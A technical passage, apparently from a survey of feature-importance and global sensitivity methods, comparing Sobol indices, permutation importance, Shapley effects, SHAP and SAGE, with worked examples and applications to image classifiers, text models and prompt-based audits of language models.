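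The procedure in effect flattens the tree's boxes along one axis and recalculates the average in each flattened box. It never has to predict an artificial case, and its computing time doesn't depend on the number of features, while the time to retrain a forest without each feature in turn grows with the square of that number. Bénard and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the total index even when features are dependent, if the trees are grown in a slightly modified way.

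Their first test used five normally distributed features. The target was 1.5x1x2 when x3 was positive and x4x5 when x3 was negative, plus noise. The correlation was 0.9 between x1 and x2, and 0.6 between x4 and x5. They trained 300 trees on 3,000 cases. The table shows averages over ten repetitions. The Breiman-Cutler scores are divided by twice the target's variance to make them comparable with the total index.

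| Feature | True total index | Sobol-MDA | Retraining | Breiman-Cutler | Limit of Breiman-Cutler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| x4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| x5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| x1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| x2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Permutation importance ranks x1 and x2 above x4 and x5, which is the wrong order for someone deciding which features to drop. The mistake would matter fairly little here, since dropping x5 loses 10 percent of the variance and dropping x1 loses 7 percent. A bigger worry is that even with 3,000 cases and five features, the score was 0.24, far from the 0.64 it should converge to. Bénard and colleagues attribute this gap to shuffled cases that land where the forest has no training data.

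The second test had 200 features in five groups of 40, with correlations of 0.8 within each group. Only one feature from each group affected the target, which was 2x1 + x41 + x81 + x121 + x161 plus noise. With 1,000 cases, the Sobol-MDA ranked these five features highest 90 percent of the time. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version did so 33 percent of the time, and the Breiman-Cutler version never did. The function has no interactions, so both permutation measures would rank the five correctly with unlimited data. With 1,000 cases, they overestimated the importance of features that are correlated with x1 but don't affect the target.

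Retraining never found all five either, although it targets the total index. The version in the test splits the data several times, which makes its estimates noisy. The Sobol-MDA was better at ranking features than at estimating their indices. It scored x1 at 0.035, while the formula implies a total index of about 0.09. The other four scored between 0.002 and 0.005, while their true index is about 0.02.

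On real data, Bénard and colleagues repeatedly dropped the lowest-scoring feature and retrained the forest. Recalculating the scores each time is important because two nearly identical features both have total indices close to zero until one is removed. The Sobol-MDA led to more accurate small models on HIV and ozone data, but to no significant improvement on a prostate data set.

### Several formulas for one quantity

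The Sobol-MDA works only for forests, but analysts have several ways to estimate the total effect for other models. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show that methods which textbooks put in separate categories have the same target. Let m be the ideal predictor, which returns the average target for cases with the given features. For squared loss, the total effect of a feature equals all of the following:

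- the average variance of m's prediction when the other features are known;
- the rise in loss when the ideal predictor without the feature replaces m (leave-one-covariate-out);
- the rise in loss when m's prediction, averaged over conditional draws of the feature, replaces the original prediction;
- half the rise in loss after conditional permutation;
- the variance of the target times the fall in R², the share of that variance that the predictions explain.

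These equalities hold even when features are dependent, unlike the match for ordinary permutation. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (Huang and Joseph, 2024) gives a short proof of the link with R² for a target without noise. The function of the other features with the smallest squared error is the average output given those features. Its squared error is the output variance that remains when those features are known. Dividing this error by the output's total variance gives both the loss in R² and the total index.

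The equalities hold in the example y = x1 + x2 + noise, with a correlation of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1. Without x1, the best prediction is 1.8x2, which has a loss of 1.36. With x1, the loss is 1, so the difference is 0.36. Conditional permutation keeps the part of x1 that x2 predicts, 0.8x2, and redraws the rest, which has variance 0.36. This raises the loss by 0.72, half of which is 0.36. Removing x1 lowers R² from 3.6/4.6 to 3.24/4.6, and multiplying the difference by 4.6, the variance of y, gives 0.36.

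The first line of the theorem in Reyero Lobo and colleagues mistakenly defines the total effect as the average variance of the target y, instead of the prediction m, given the other features. That variance includes the noise, so it is 1.36 instead of 0.36 in the example, and would be 1 instead of 0 for a completely irrelevant feature. Their proof starts from the second line, so the other equalities are unaffected.

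Molnar warns in his textbook that leave-one-covariate-out, which retrains the model without a feature, describes how a learning algorithm reacts to the missing feature, while permutation methods describe one particular model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that the procedures differ but argue that analysts can still compare the results, because each procedure estimates the same property of the population. On a data set of bicycle rentals, the methods that target the total effect produced similar values and rankings, though the results from retraining varied more.

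Ordinary permutation importance is not on the list because it has a different limit when features are dependent. But for the ideal predictor, it is zero for exactly the features whose total effect is zero. If a feature adds nothing once the others are known, the ideal predictor does not depend on it, so shuffling it has no effect. Ordinary and conditional permutation can therefore identify the same irrelevant features but rank the relevant ones differently.

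The link with variance is also specific to squared loss. Suppose a feature moves a classifier's probability for "will repay" between 0.7 and 0.9. Shuffling the feature changes the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy, because the predicted class stays the same. With cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probabilities for the true class, leave-one-covariate-out measures conditional mutual information instead. This is the information the feature adds about the target when the other features are known.

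### Sobol-CPI and double robustness

Conditional permutation requires drawing realistic values of the feature. One method is to predict the feature from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. This produces correct draws if the errors have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features, as they do in normally distributed data. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) use this method to estimate the total effect, and call the estimator Sobol-CPI, where CPI stands for conditional permutation importance.

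For each case, Sobol-CPI draws several values of the feature, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. It then compares the loss of this average with the original loss. With k draws, the rise in loss converges to the total effect times (1 + 1/k), so the method multiplies the rise by k/(k + 1). With a single draw, the result is that of ordinary conditional permutation divided by 2. A 2021 theorem by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou omitted this factor of 2 and equated conditional permutation with dropping the feature.

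With a single draw, Sobol-CPI has a useful property called double robustness. If a feature is irrelevant once the others are known, its score approaches zero when either of two conditions holds:

- The model ignores the feature. New values then don't change the predictions, however unrealistic they are.
- The draws are correct. The new value then has the same relationship to the other features and to the target as the old one had, so the average loss stays the same even if the model is wrong.

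Leave-one-covariate-out has no such protection, because it subtracts the errors of two separately trained models, and these errors rarely cancel. In linear regression with a few features, 100 training cases and a noise variance of 1, removing an irrelevant feature improves the loss by about 0.01 on average, because the smaller model has less to estimate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that in a linear model with normally distributed features, this bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training cases. The bias of conditional permutation shrinks with the square of that number, so ten times as many cases reduce it a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

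The advantage depends on the features being easier to predict from one another than the target is. This may be true of some data, such as measurements from one device, but it isn't guaranteed. In a simulation with 50 features and a target with many interactions, Reyero Lobo and colleagues made the draws with a simple linear method and predicted the target with a combination of several learning algorithms. The estimates for an important feature converged to the true total effect, and those for irrelevant features varied less than with retraining.

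Deciding whether a small score is really zero requires a statistical test. The usual confidence intervals fail because the estimate's variance shrinks towards zero for irrelevant features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead use a Wilcoxon test, which is based on the ranks of the differences between each case's loss before and after the feature is replaced. If the replacement values are drawn from an imperfect estimate of the conditional distribution, the false positive rate can exceed its intended level, but by no more than the distance between the estimated and true distributions. When they added an artificial irrelevant feature to a breast cancer data set, the test controlled false positives and still found real features that mattered.

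### Variance against loss

Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude from these equalities that it is "artificial" to distinguish methods that measure how much the predictions vary from methods that measure how much the loss rises, if both have the same target. Fumagalli and colleagues keep the distinction. They place Sobol indices under sensitivity, which concerns the variance of a model's predictions, and permutation importance under risk, which concerns the loss against the true outcome.

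The total index, permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out can all give different values when a model uses an irrelevant feature. Suppose the truth is y = x1 + noise, but the fitted model is x1 + 0.5x2, where both features are independent and standard normal. The predictions have a variance of 1.25, and x2 contributes 0.25 of it, so its total index is 0.2. Its permutation importance is zero because x2 is unrelated to the target, so the 0.5x2 term adds the same expected error before and after shuffling. Retraining without x2 could lower the loss by 0.25, so leave-one-covariate-out gives −0.25.

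The next table compares the three measures for x2, assuming that retraining finds the best model without it.

| Truth (plus noise) | Fitted model | Total effect in the model | Half the permutation importance | Leave-one-covariate-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| x1 + x2 | x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three values are equal only in the last row, where the model is correct. The first two rows have the same fitted model, so the model's total effect is the same, but the loss-based measures differ because the truth differs. For independent features, half the permutation importance equals the average covariance between the truth and the model's prediction as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. If the model is correct, the truth and the prediction are the same, so this covariance is a variance. If the model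 has the wrong sign for a feature, the covariance is negative, and shuffling the feature improves the predictions.

For the same flawed model, the Sobol-CPI score depends on the number of draws. In the first row of the table, x2 scores 0 with one draw but about −0.245 with 100, because averaging over many draws removes x2 from the prediction and so corrects the model's mistake. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore recommend few draws for detecting irrelevant features and many for measuring the important ones.

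So the claim that the distinction is artificial holds for the ideal predictor but not for a flawed one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues define importance for the ideal predictor and treat a fitted model's flaws as estimation errors. This makes sense if the aim is to learn which features carry information about the target. But someone auditing a bank's credit model needs to explain its flaws too. In the example, an applicant's score changes by half a point for every unit of x2, and a permutation importance of zero would not show this.

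The choice of cases can also hide the problem. If least squares produced the coefficient of 0.5 by fitting noise, x2 happens to be correlated with the target in the training data. Shuffling x2 in the training data then raises the loss by about 0.5, twice the model's total effect, while shuffling it in new cases does not raise the loss. An analyst can check for this by calculating both the total index and the permutation importance on new cases. If a feature has a high total index but no permutation importance, the model relies on it without any benefit.

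## Shapley values in sensitivity analysis and in machine learning

For independent inputs, first-order indices leave out interactions and total indices count each interaction more than once, so neither set divides the variance exactly among the inputs. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in game theory for splitting a team's payoff among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is present. Sensitivity analysts and machine learning researchers now both use his rule, treating the inputs as the members of the team.

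### The formula and its axioms

The analyst first chooses a value function, val(u), which assigns a payoff to every group u of inputs and zero to the empty group. The inputs then join one at a time in some order, and each gets credit for the rise in value when it joins. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. An equivalent formula runs over groups instead of orders:

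φi = (1/d) × the sum over u of [val(u and i) − val(u)] / C(d − 1, |u|)

The sum covers every group u that does not contain input i. Here |u| is the number of inputs in u, and C(d − 1, |u|) is the number of groups of that size that exclude i.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms, which Owen and Prieur call "very compelling":

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group.
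- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each input's share is the sum of its two shares.

In the running example, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, let the value of a group of inputs be the variance it explains. Each input alone explains 1. The pair x1 and x2 explains 3, because it also accounts for their product, while either of them with x3 explains 2. All three explain 5. The inputs can be added to the group in six orders. Adding x1 raises the explained variance by 1 in the two orders where it comes first, by 2 when it follows x2 alone, by 1 when it follows x3 alone, and by 3 in the two orders where it comes last. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of these six increases, 11/6, or about 1.83.

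### Variance, predictions and performance

Dividing these shares by the total variance gives the Shapley effects, which Art Owen introduced in 2014. They are 0.367 each for x1 and x2, and 0.267 for x3. When the inputs are independent, the formula splits the variance of each interaction equally among its inputs, so x1 gets all of its own term, half of x1x2 and a third of x1x2x3. A Shapley effect therefore lies between the first-order index, which excludes an input's interactions, and the total index, which includes them in full. For x1, these indices are 0.2 and 0.6.

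Statisticians had the same idea for linear regression much earlier. In a 1980 book, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold averaged the rise in R² when a variable enters a regression, over all orders of entry.

SHAP values use the same formula to divide a single prediction among the features. The value of a group of features is the model's average prediction when only those features are known, minus the overall average. At (1, 1, 1), the running example gives SHAP values of 11/6, 11/6 and 4/3, which add up to the prediction of 5. At (1, −1, 1), the prediction is −1 and the SHAP values are 1/6, −11/6 and 2/3. x1 equals 1 at both points, but at the second point both of its interactions are negative, and its shares of them nearly cancel its own term.

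*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies the formula to predictive performance. Its method, SAGE, defines the value of a group of features as the reduction in average loss when the model uses those features instead of always predicting the average. The following table compares the results for the running example, assuming squared loss, a perfect model and no noise.

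| What the formula divides | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (Shapley effects × 5) | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Prediction at (1, 1, 1) | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Prediction at (1, −1, 1) | 0.17 | −1.83 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Reduction in loss at (1, −1, 1) | −1.5 | 4.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Average reduction in loss (SAGE) | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |

The last row averages the row above it over all cases. Covert and colleagues point out that SAGE values are averages of SHAP values for the loss, not for the prediction. An input's SHAP values for the loss and for the prediction can have different signs. At (1, −1, 1), for example, x1 raises the prediction slightly but makes it less accurate on average, because the true output is below zero.

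Summarising ordinary SHAP values over a data set does not give Shapley effects. The variance of x1's SHAP values is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 = 1.36, while its share of the output variance is 1.83. A SHAP value includes half of the term x1x2, which has only a quarter of the term's variance, whereas a Shapley effect includes half of that variance. Users more often average the absolute SHAP values, which gives about 0.83, 0.83 and 0.80 and makes x3 look almost as important as the others. For independent inputs, the covariance between a feature's SHAP values and the predictions equals the feature's Shapley effect, which for x1 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83.

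SAGE values and Shapley effects also differ when the model is wrong. In the earlier example, where the true response is x1 plus noise and the fitted model is x1 + 0.5x2, x2 has a positive Shapley effect but a SAGE value of −0.25, because using it makes the predictions worse.

*Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) builds a different payoff from products of partial derivatives. The Shapley value of input i is its average squared derivative plus half the sum, over the other inputs j, of |average of (∂f/∂xi × ∂f/∂xj)|, so computing it needs no sum over groups. In the running example it gives 4, 4 and 3, or shares of 0.364, 0.364 and 0.273, which are close to the Shapley effects. But the products don't measure interaction, since their average is 1 even for the additive function f = x1 + x2.

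### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues arrange these methods by how much of the interactions between features they include. A pure effect is what a feature adds when no other feature is known, a partial effect is its Shapley value, and a full effect is what it adds when all the others are known.

| Payoff | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Partial dependence minus the average prediction | SHAP value | Change when the feature is removed |
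| Variance of the predictions | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
| Predictive performance | Gain from the feature alone | SAGE value | Permutation importance |

In the running example, the values for x1 are 1, 1.83 and 3 in every row of the table. This assumes that the single case is (1, 1, 1), the indices are in units of variance, the model is perfect and the analyst halves the permutation importance. As the table shows, two explanations of the same model can disagree without either being faulty, because they can measure different kinds of effect. For example, comparing a partial dependence plot with permutation importance means comparing a pure effect with a full one.

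Fumagalli and colleagues show the difference on a boosted-tree model of California house prices, using marginal replacement. Median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, because it interacted with latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at pure effects might have dropped median income.

They also found a negative pure interaction between latitude and longitude, which they interpret as redundancy. This quantity is a variance when features are independent, so the negative sign comes from dependence. With marginal replacement, however, it probably means that the two features' effects tend to cancel. For f = x1 + x2 with unit-variance inputs and a correlation of 0.8, the inputs are largely redundant, but the same calculation gives 3.6 − 1 − 1 = +1.6.

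### Why Shapley effects suit dependent inputs

For that same function, the Shapley effects are 0.5 each, while neither the first-order nor the total indices add up to 1. Shapley effects add up to 1 however the inputs depend on each other, because the gains from adding inputs one at a time sum to the full variance in every order. They are also never negative, because knowing one more input can't reduce the variance that the best prediction explains. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, present these two properties as the main advantages.

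Owen and Prieur presented Shapley effects as an alternative to importance measures based on the hierarchical decomposition for dependent inputs. Those measures can be negative, in which case an input that the function does not depend on, with an importance of zero, would rank above one that it does depend on. Shapley effects are never negative, and they require only a finite variance, even if some combinations of inputs never occur. They also stay the same if the analyst replaces an input with a one-to-one transformation of it, such as its logarithm.

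The values are guaranteed to be non-negative only under conditional replacement. If f = x1 + 3x2 and the correlation is −0.8, marginal replacement gives x1 a share of 1 − 2.4 = −1.4 out of a total variance of 5.2.

Iooss and Prieur show that the bounds from the independent case can also fail when inputs are dependent. With two inputs, a Shapley effect is the average of the first-order and total indices, so it still lies between them, but with three inputs it may not. Suppose f = x2 − x1, where x2 is x1 plus an independent quantity of the same variance, and x3 is an exact copy of x1. On its own, x1 explains none of the variance of f, so its first-order index is 0. It also adds nothing once x2 and x3 are known, so its total index is 0. But x1 does add information when x2 is known and x3 isn't, so its Shapley effect is 1/12.

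Shapley effects divide the output variance among the inputs, but they combine the contributions of interaction and dependence instead of separating them, as *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) notes. For example, two independent inputs in f = x1x2 get 0.5 each, as do two correlated inputs in f = x1 + x2.

The computation is also heavy, because the number of groups doubles with each added input. In 2016 Eunhye Song and colleagues proposed sampling random orderings of the inputs instead of using all of them. They also proved that the Shapley effects stay the same if a group's value is defined as the variance that remains when all inputs outside the group are known.

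Engineers use Shapley effects to study rare failures, setting the output to 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) write in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that existing methods typically handle fewer than ten inputs. Their own method estimates the effects for more inputs from a single sample of failing runs, without running the simulator again.

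### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Suppose again that y = x1, and that x2 is unused but has a correlation of 0.6 with x1. x2 explains 0.36 of the variance if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.18. This leaves 0.82 for x1. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to inputs that add nothing to any group, and x2 adds 0.36 to the empty group.

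Reyero Lobo and colleagues reproduced this with SAGE. They generated 10,000 cases with two normally distributed features, also with a correlation of 0.6, and a target proportional to the first. They fitted a gradient boosting model and repeated the experiment 100 times. SAGE assigned the second feature clearly nonzero importance, which could lead a scientist to report a false discovery.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a minimal axiom to rule this out, which says that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it is independent of the target given all the other features. The total index satisfies this axiom under standard assumptions about the noise, but Shapley effects don't. If two features are exact copies, each is independent of the target given the other, so the axiom would give both zero importance. To avoid this, they assume that no feature is an exact function of the others.

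Marginal replacement also avoids the problem. The theory of SAGE uses conditional replacement, but Covert and colleagues' sampling algorithm uses marginal replacement, so some users may get the answer the minimal axiom requires without having chosen to.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to the Shapley axioms. They see no reason to care how a feature performs in bad models, yet the formula averages over every group of features, and most groups produce models that predict badly. They also question why importance should add up when features interact. Finally, they find Shapley values hard to interpret. A total effect of 7.2 means that the squared error would rise by 7.2 without the feature, but a Shapley value of 7.2 has no such direct meaning.

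Their own axioms start from the regression function, which gives the average target for each combination of features:

- Importance is zero exactly when the regression function doesn't depend on the feature.
- Importance doesn't depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
- If the regression function is linear, importance is the squared coefficient.

The marginal total effect, which removes the influence of correlation, satisfies all three when divided by the feature's variance. For y = x1, it gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 at any correlation below 1. But calculating it requires extrapolation. In one simulation, the target was 5 times a feature plus noise, and a second feature was 3 times the square of the first plus noise. The estimate was far too low because the two features fill only a thin curved band. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction for correlation a "Faustian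 bargain". They recommend instead the ordinary total effect divided by the feature's variance that remains once the other features are known. This equals the squared coefficient in linear models, but correlation can still affect it in other models.

Defenders of shared credit reasonably reply that an analyst may wrongly conclude that neither of two nearly identical features matters, because the total index is close to zero for each of them. Brian Williamson and Jean Feng made this argument for Shapley values in 2020. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that the right treatment depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house overlap, so an analyst would discount both when measuring unique contributions, but not when looking for features that are useful for predicting prices.

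Shared credit makes most sense when both features are worth studying, for example when a laboratory can measure x2 cheaply but not x1. Even then, the first-order and total indices are more informative than the Shapley effect. The first-order index of 0.36 measures how much x2 can predict on its own, and the total index of 0 means that x2 is unnecessary once x1 is known. The Shapley effect of 0.18 averages the two indices, and a reader can't recover either from it.

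### Proportional marginal effects

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) still divides the whole variance among the inputs but changes how they share it. It defines a group's value as its total index, the share of variance that remains when all the inputs outside the group are known. With two inputs, each first receives its own value, and the surplus is then divided. Shapley's rule splits the surplus equally, while the proportional rule splits it in proportion to the inputs' own values.

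For y = x1 with a correlation of 0.6, x1's own value is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, x2's is 0, and the surplus is 0.36. Shapley's rule gives 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82 and 0.18, as before. The proportional rule gives all the surplus to x1, so the shares are 1 and 0. With more inputs, the proportional rule also averages over orders, but weights them unequally. Herin and colleagues prove that inputs the model doesn't need get zero and all the others get a positive share, provided that no input is an exact function of the rest.

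The difference is even clearer when a model barely uses an input. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the example y = x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, where x3 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The Shapley effect of x3 is 0.2028, but its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005. A total index near zero would also show that x3 is dispensable, but total indices don't add up to 1.

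The proportional rule also has weaknesses. If y = x1 + 2x2 + x3 and x2 and x3 are strongly correlated, it gives x2 four times as much as x3, however close the correlation is to 1, whereas their Shapley effects become almost equal as the correlation approaches 1. The ratio of four is right for a known formula, but with real data and a correlation near 1, an analyst can hardly distinguish coefficients of 2 and 1 from coefficients of 1 and 2. The two rules also differ when inputs are independent. In the running example, the proportional effects are 0.357, 0.357 and 0.286, so x3 gets a little more than it would from an equal split of the interactions.

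Herin and colleagues recommend calculating their proportional effects alongside Shapley effects. If an input has a clear Shapley effect but a proportional effect of zero, its influence must come from its correlation with other inputs.

Their method assumes a deterministic model. With a finite, noisy sample, the estimated total index of an unused input is rarely exactly zero. Cho and Joseph therefore first select the inputs that seem to matter, calculate proportional effects for those alone and set the rest to zero. If the selection keeps 4 of 20 inputs, the final calculation covers 16 groups of inputs instead of about a million. However, the result depends on the selection, and a wrongly discarded input gets no credit.

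### Regional explanations

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that SHAP values can credit an irrelevant feature even when the features are independent and the values are calculated exactly. In one example, there are six features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The model predicts x1 + x2 when x6 is zero or negative, and x3 + x4 when x6 is positive.

For a case with x1 = x2 = 0.2, x3 = x4 = 0.8 and x6 = −0.5, the prediction is 0.4, and changing x3 or x4 would not affect it. Yet x3 and x4 have SHAP values of 0.2 each, while x1 and x2 get 0.15 each and x6 gets −0.3. In half of the orders, x3 joins before x6, when it is still uncertain which formula applies, and is credited with half of its value. This happens because a SHAP value compares the case with the whole population, and x3 matters for half of that population. The full effect is the better measure for someone who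 wants to know what this prediction depends on, because removing x3 changes nothing once x6 is known.

Amoukou and Brunel propose a compromise between local and global explanations:

1. Train a model with all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each case, record how much the loss rises when each feature is missing.
3. Group the cases with similar patterns of losses into regions.
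4. Average the rises within each region, and use these averages to explain every case in it.

They tested whether the highest-scoring features were those that determined each prediction, leaving out features such as x6 that only select the formula. On the function above, their method was right 97 percent of the time and SHAP 41 percent. On a harder function with interactions, their method was right 67 percent of the time and SHAP 44 percent.

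The figure of 41 percent is hard to reconcile with the function. When x6 is negative, the exact SHAP values for x1 and x2 are three quarters of those variables' values, and the SHAP values for x3 and x4 are one quarter of theirs. The two largest SHAP values should therefore belong to the correct variables about 80 percent of the time. The flaw in SHAP is real but probably smaller than the experiment suggests.

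The regional method can also fail to find the regions. If the model predicts x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when it is negative, the rise in squared loss is x2² for both features on both sides, so the grouping can't distinguish the two sides. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the prediction, which differs between them. Since every case in a region gets the same explanation, two loan applicants in one region would receive identical scores even if a high income helped one and a low income hurt the other.

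## Pixels, words and internal components as inputs

Most of the simulators and tabular models described so far have inputs with names and plausible ranges. An engineer knows what a dyke height of 8 metres means and how high anyone would build one. A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, none of which means much alone or has an obvious distribution. The same problem arises with words in a sentence and with activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. The analyst therefore has to define a manageable set of inputs and a distribution for them, and the results depend on those choices.

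With small images, every pixel can be treated as an input, as Sadeghi and Matwin did when they compared methods on handwritten digits. The methods disagreed mostly about the top of the ranking, since the 684 highest-ranked of the 784 pixels gave almost the same accuracy whichever method was used to rank them. Sampling each pixel independently over its full range is also a problem, because the sampled images look like static and the indices describe how the network responds to them.

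### Masks over image regions

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, replaced the pixels with a much smaller set of inputs. They divided an image into a grid of 11 by 11 regions and gave each region a random number m between 0 and 1. These 121 numbers, called a mask, are the inputs. The mask fades each pixel towards a baseline colour:

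new value = m × original value + (1 − m) × baseline

With a black baseline of 0, a pixel of brightness 200 in a region with m = 0.25 becomes 50. The output is the classifier's score for one class, such as "lynx". The total indices then rank the regions.

Fel and colleagues used the two-matrix method with 32 base points and 121 inputs, so one explanation took 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 model runs. Treating each of the 50,176 pixels as an input would take about 1.6 million runs. Simulator studies usually need far more than 32 base points, but a heat map only needs a rough ranking of the inputs. Fel and colleagues also drew the masks from a sequence that covers the space more evenly than random numbers do.

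They tested the explanations by deleting pixels in order of importance and tracking the class score, which should fall quickly if the order is right. For the classifier ResNet50V2, the total indices scored 0.121 (lower is better), the first-order indices 0.170 and a random order 0.235, so interactions seem to matter. In one photograph, the tips of a lynx's ears were important only in combination with an eye. The total indices still scored 0.121 with 2,460 runs, but worsened to 0.151 with 492. RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks, scored 0.127 with 8,000 runs.

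Covering one region at a time scored 0.350, which is worse than the random order. Ignoring interactions would not normally make an explanation worse than chance, so this comparison is hard to trust. The test also favours mask-based methods because it replaces pixels with a constant colour, much as the masks do.

A total index has no sign, so a region can rank highly because covering it raises the score. In a picture of a cat and a dog, covering the dog may make the classifier more confident about the cat. Fel and colleagues therefore proposed a signed version, which covers each region alone and makes its index positive if the score falls and negative if the score rises.

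### Removing words

A word can't be partly dimmed like a pixel, so for text Fel and colleagues kept each word whose mask value was above 0.5 and removed the rest, which was half of the words on average. They applied this to film reviews and BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. In a similar deletion test, where lower scores are better, the total indices scored 0.662, while removing one word at a time scored 0.531. They then kept the same classifier but changed the invented distribution of inputs by lowering the threshold to 0.05, which removes about one word in twenty, and the total indices' score improved to 0.527.

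The removal rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose a review contains the words "superb", "wonderful" and "nice". The model's score is 1 if at least one of "superb" and "wonderful" remains, plus 0.3 if "nice" remains. Removing "superb" changes the score only when "wonderful" is also missing, whereas removing "nice" always lowers the score by 0.3.

| Chance of removing each word | Total effect of "superb" | Total effect of "nice" |
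|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.0225 |
| 5% | 0.0024 | 0.0043 |

"Superb" is more than five times as important as "nice" at the higher deletion rate, and about half as important at the lower one. Neither rate is more correct, because people don't write reviews by deleting words at random. The lower rate keeps the text closer to something a person might write, but it rarely removes both words when either can stand in for the other.

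### Brightness, rotation and tilt

Another option is to vary conditions that affect the whole image. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* for classifiers that inspect products in factories. One classifier sorts photographs of welds into good welds and five types of defect. They took a single photograph, multiplied its brightness by a factor between 0 and 2, and rotated it by up to 30 degrees and tilted it by up to 20 degrees in either direction. They ran the classifier on 1,000 combinations of these changes and calculated the Sobol indices from a polynomial surrogate.

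| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.370 |
| Brightness | 0.171 |
| Rotation | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three | 0.061 |

These inputs are few and have clear meanings, so the problem is now much like a simulator study. A factory can also act on the results, for example by fixing the camera more firmly. But the ranking depends on the range chosen for each input. Suppose the model's output is linear in tilt when the other two inputs are fixed. Halving the range of tilt would then cut every variance term that contains tilt to a quarter. The first-order index of tilt would fall from 0.37 to 0.19, behind brightness at 0.35 and rotation at 0.23. The right range for each input is therefore the one that occurs in the factory, which can be measured.

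Bahr and colleagues also tested a classifier that BMW uses to check the emblems on its cars. They took 100 real photographs at different angles and light levels instead of altering an image by computer. The interaction between brightness and rotation had the largest share, at 0.403. Some of this probably comes from the chosen brightness range, which started at complete darkness. A black photograph looks the same at every angle, so rotation can only matter when there is light. The surrogate was also much less accurate than it was for the welds, with a relative error of 0.23 compared with 0.057.

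The weld indices describe one photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether other photographs would give similar indices. Repeating the analysis on a few hundred photographs would show how much the indices vary.

### Applicants described in a prompt

A short list of facts in a language model's prompt can provide convenient inputs. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, asked models whether a university should admit an applicant. The prompt gave the university and the applicant's grade average from 1 to 4, number of student clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. The output was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

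For Llama-3.1-8B, the first-order index was 0.41 for grades, 0.07 for letters, 0.02 for clubs and 0.01 for the university. If the test covers all combinations evenly, the remaining 0.49 of the variance comes from interactions, perhaps because good letters help only applicants with good grades. Grades had an index of 0.63 in Ministral-8B and 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The range of grades matters here too. Few people with a grade average of 1 apply to Harvard, one of the two universities in the prompts. If the grades ran only from 3 to 4, in the same half-point steps, their variance would be a sixth as large. Grades could then appear to have much less influence on the model's output.

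A similar test on credit scoring used 1,000 real applicant profiles, in which some attributes are correlated. For Llama-3.1-8B, the five largest first-order indices add up to 1.05, but the true indices of independent inputs cannot add up to more than 1. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that correlation may distort the values. Small samples within each category may also have inflated them.

### Steering vectors

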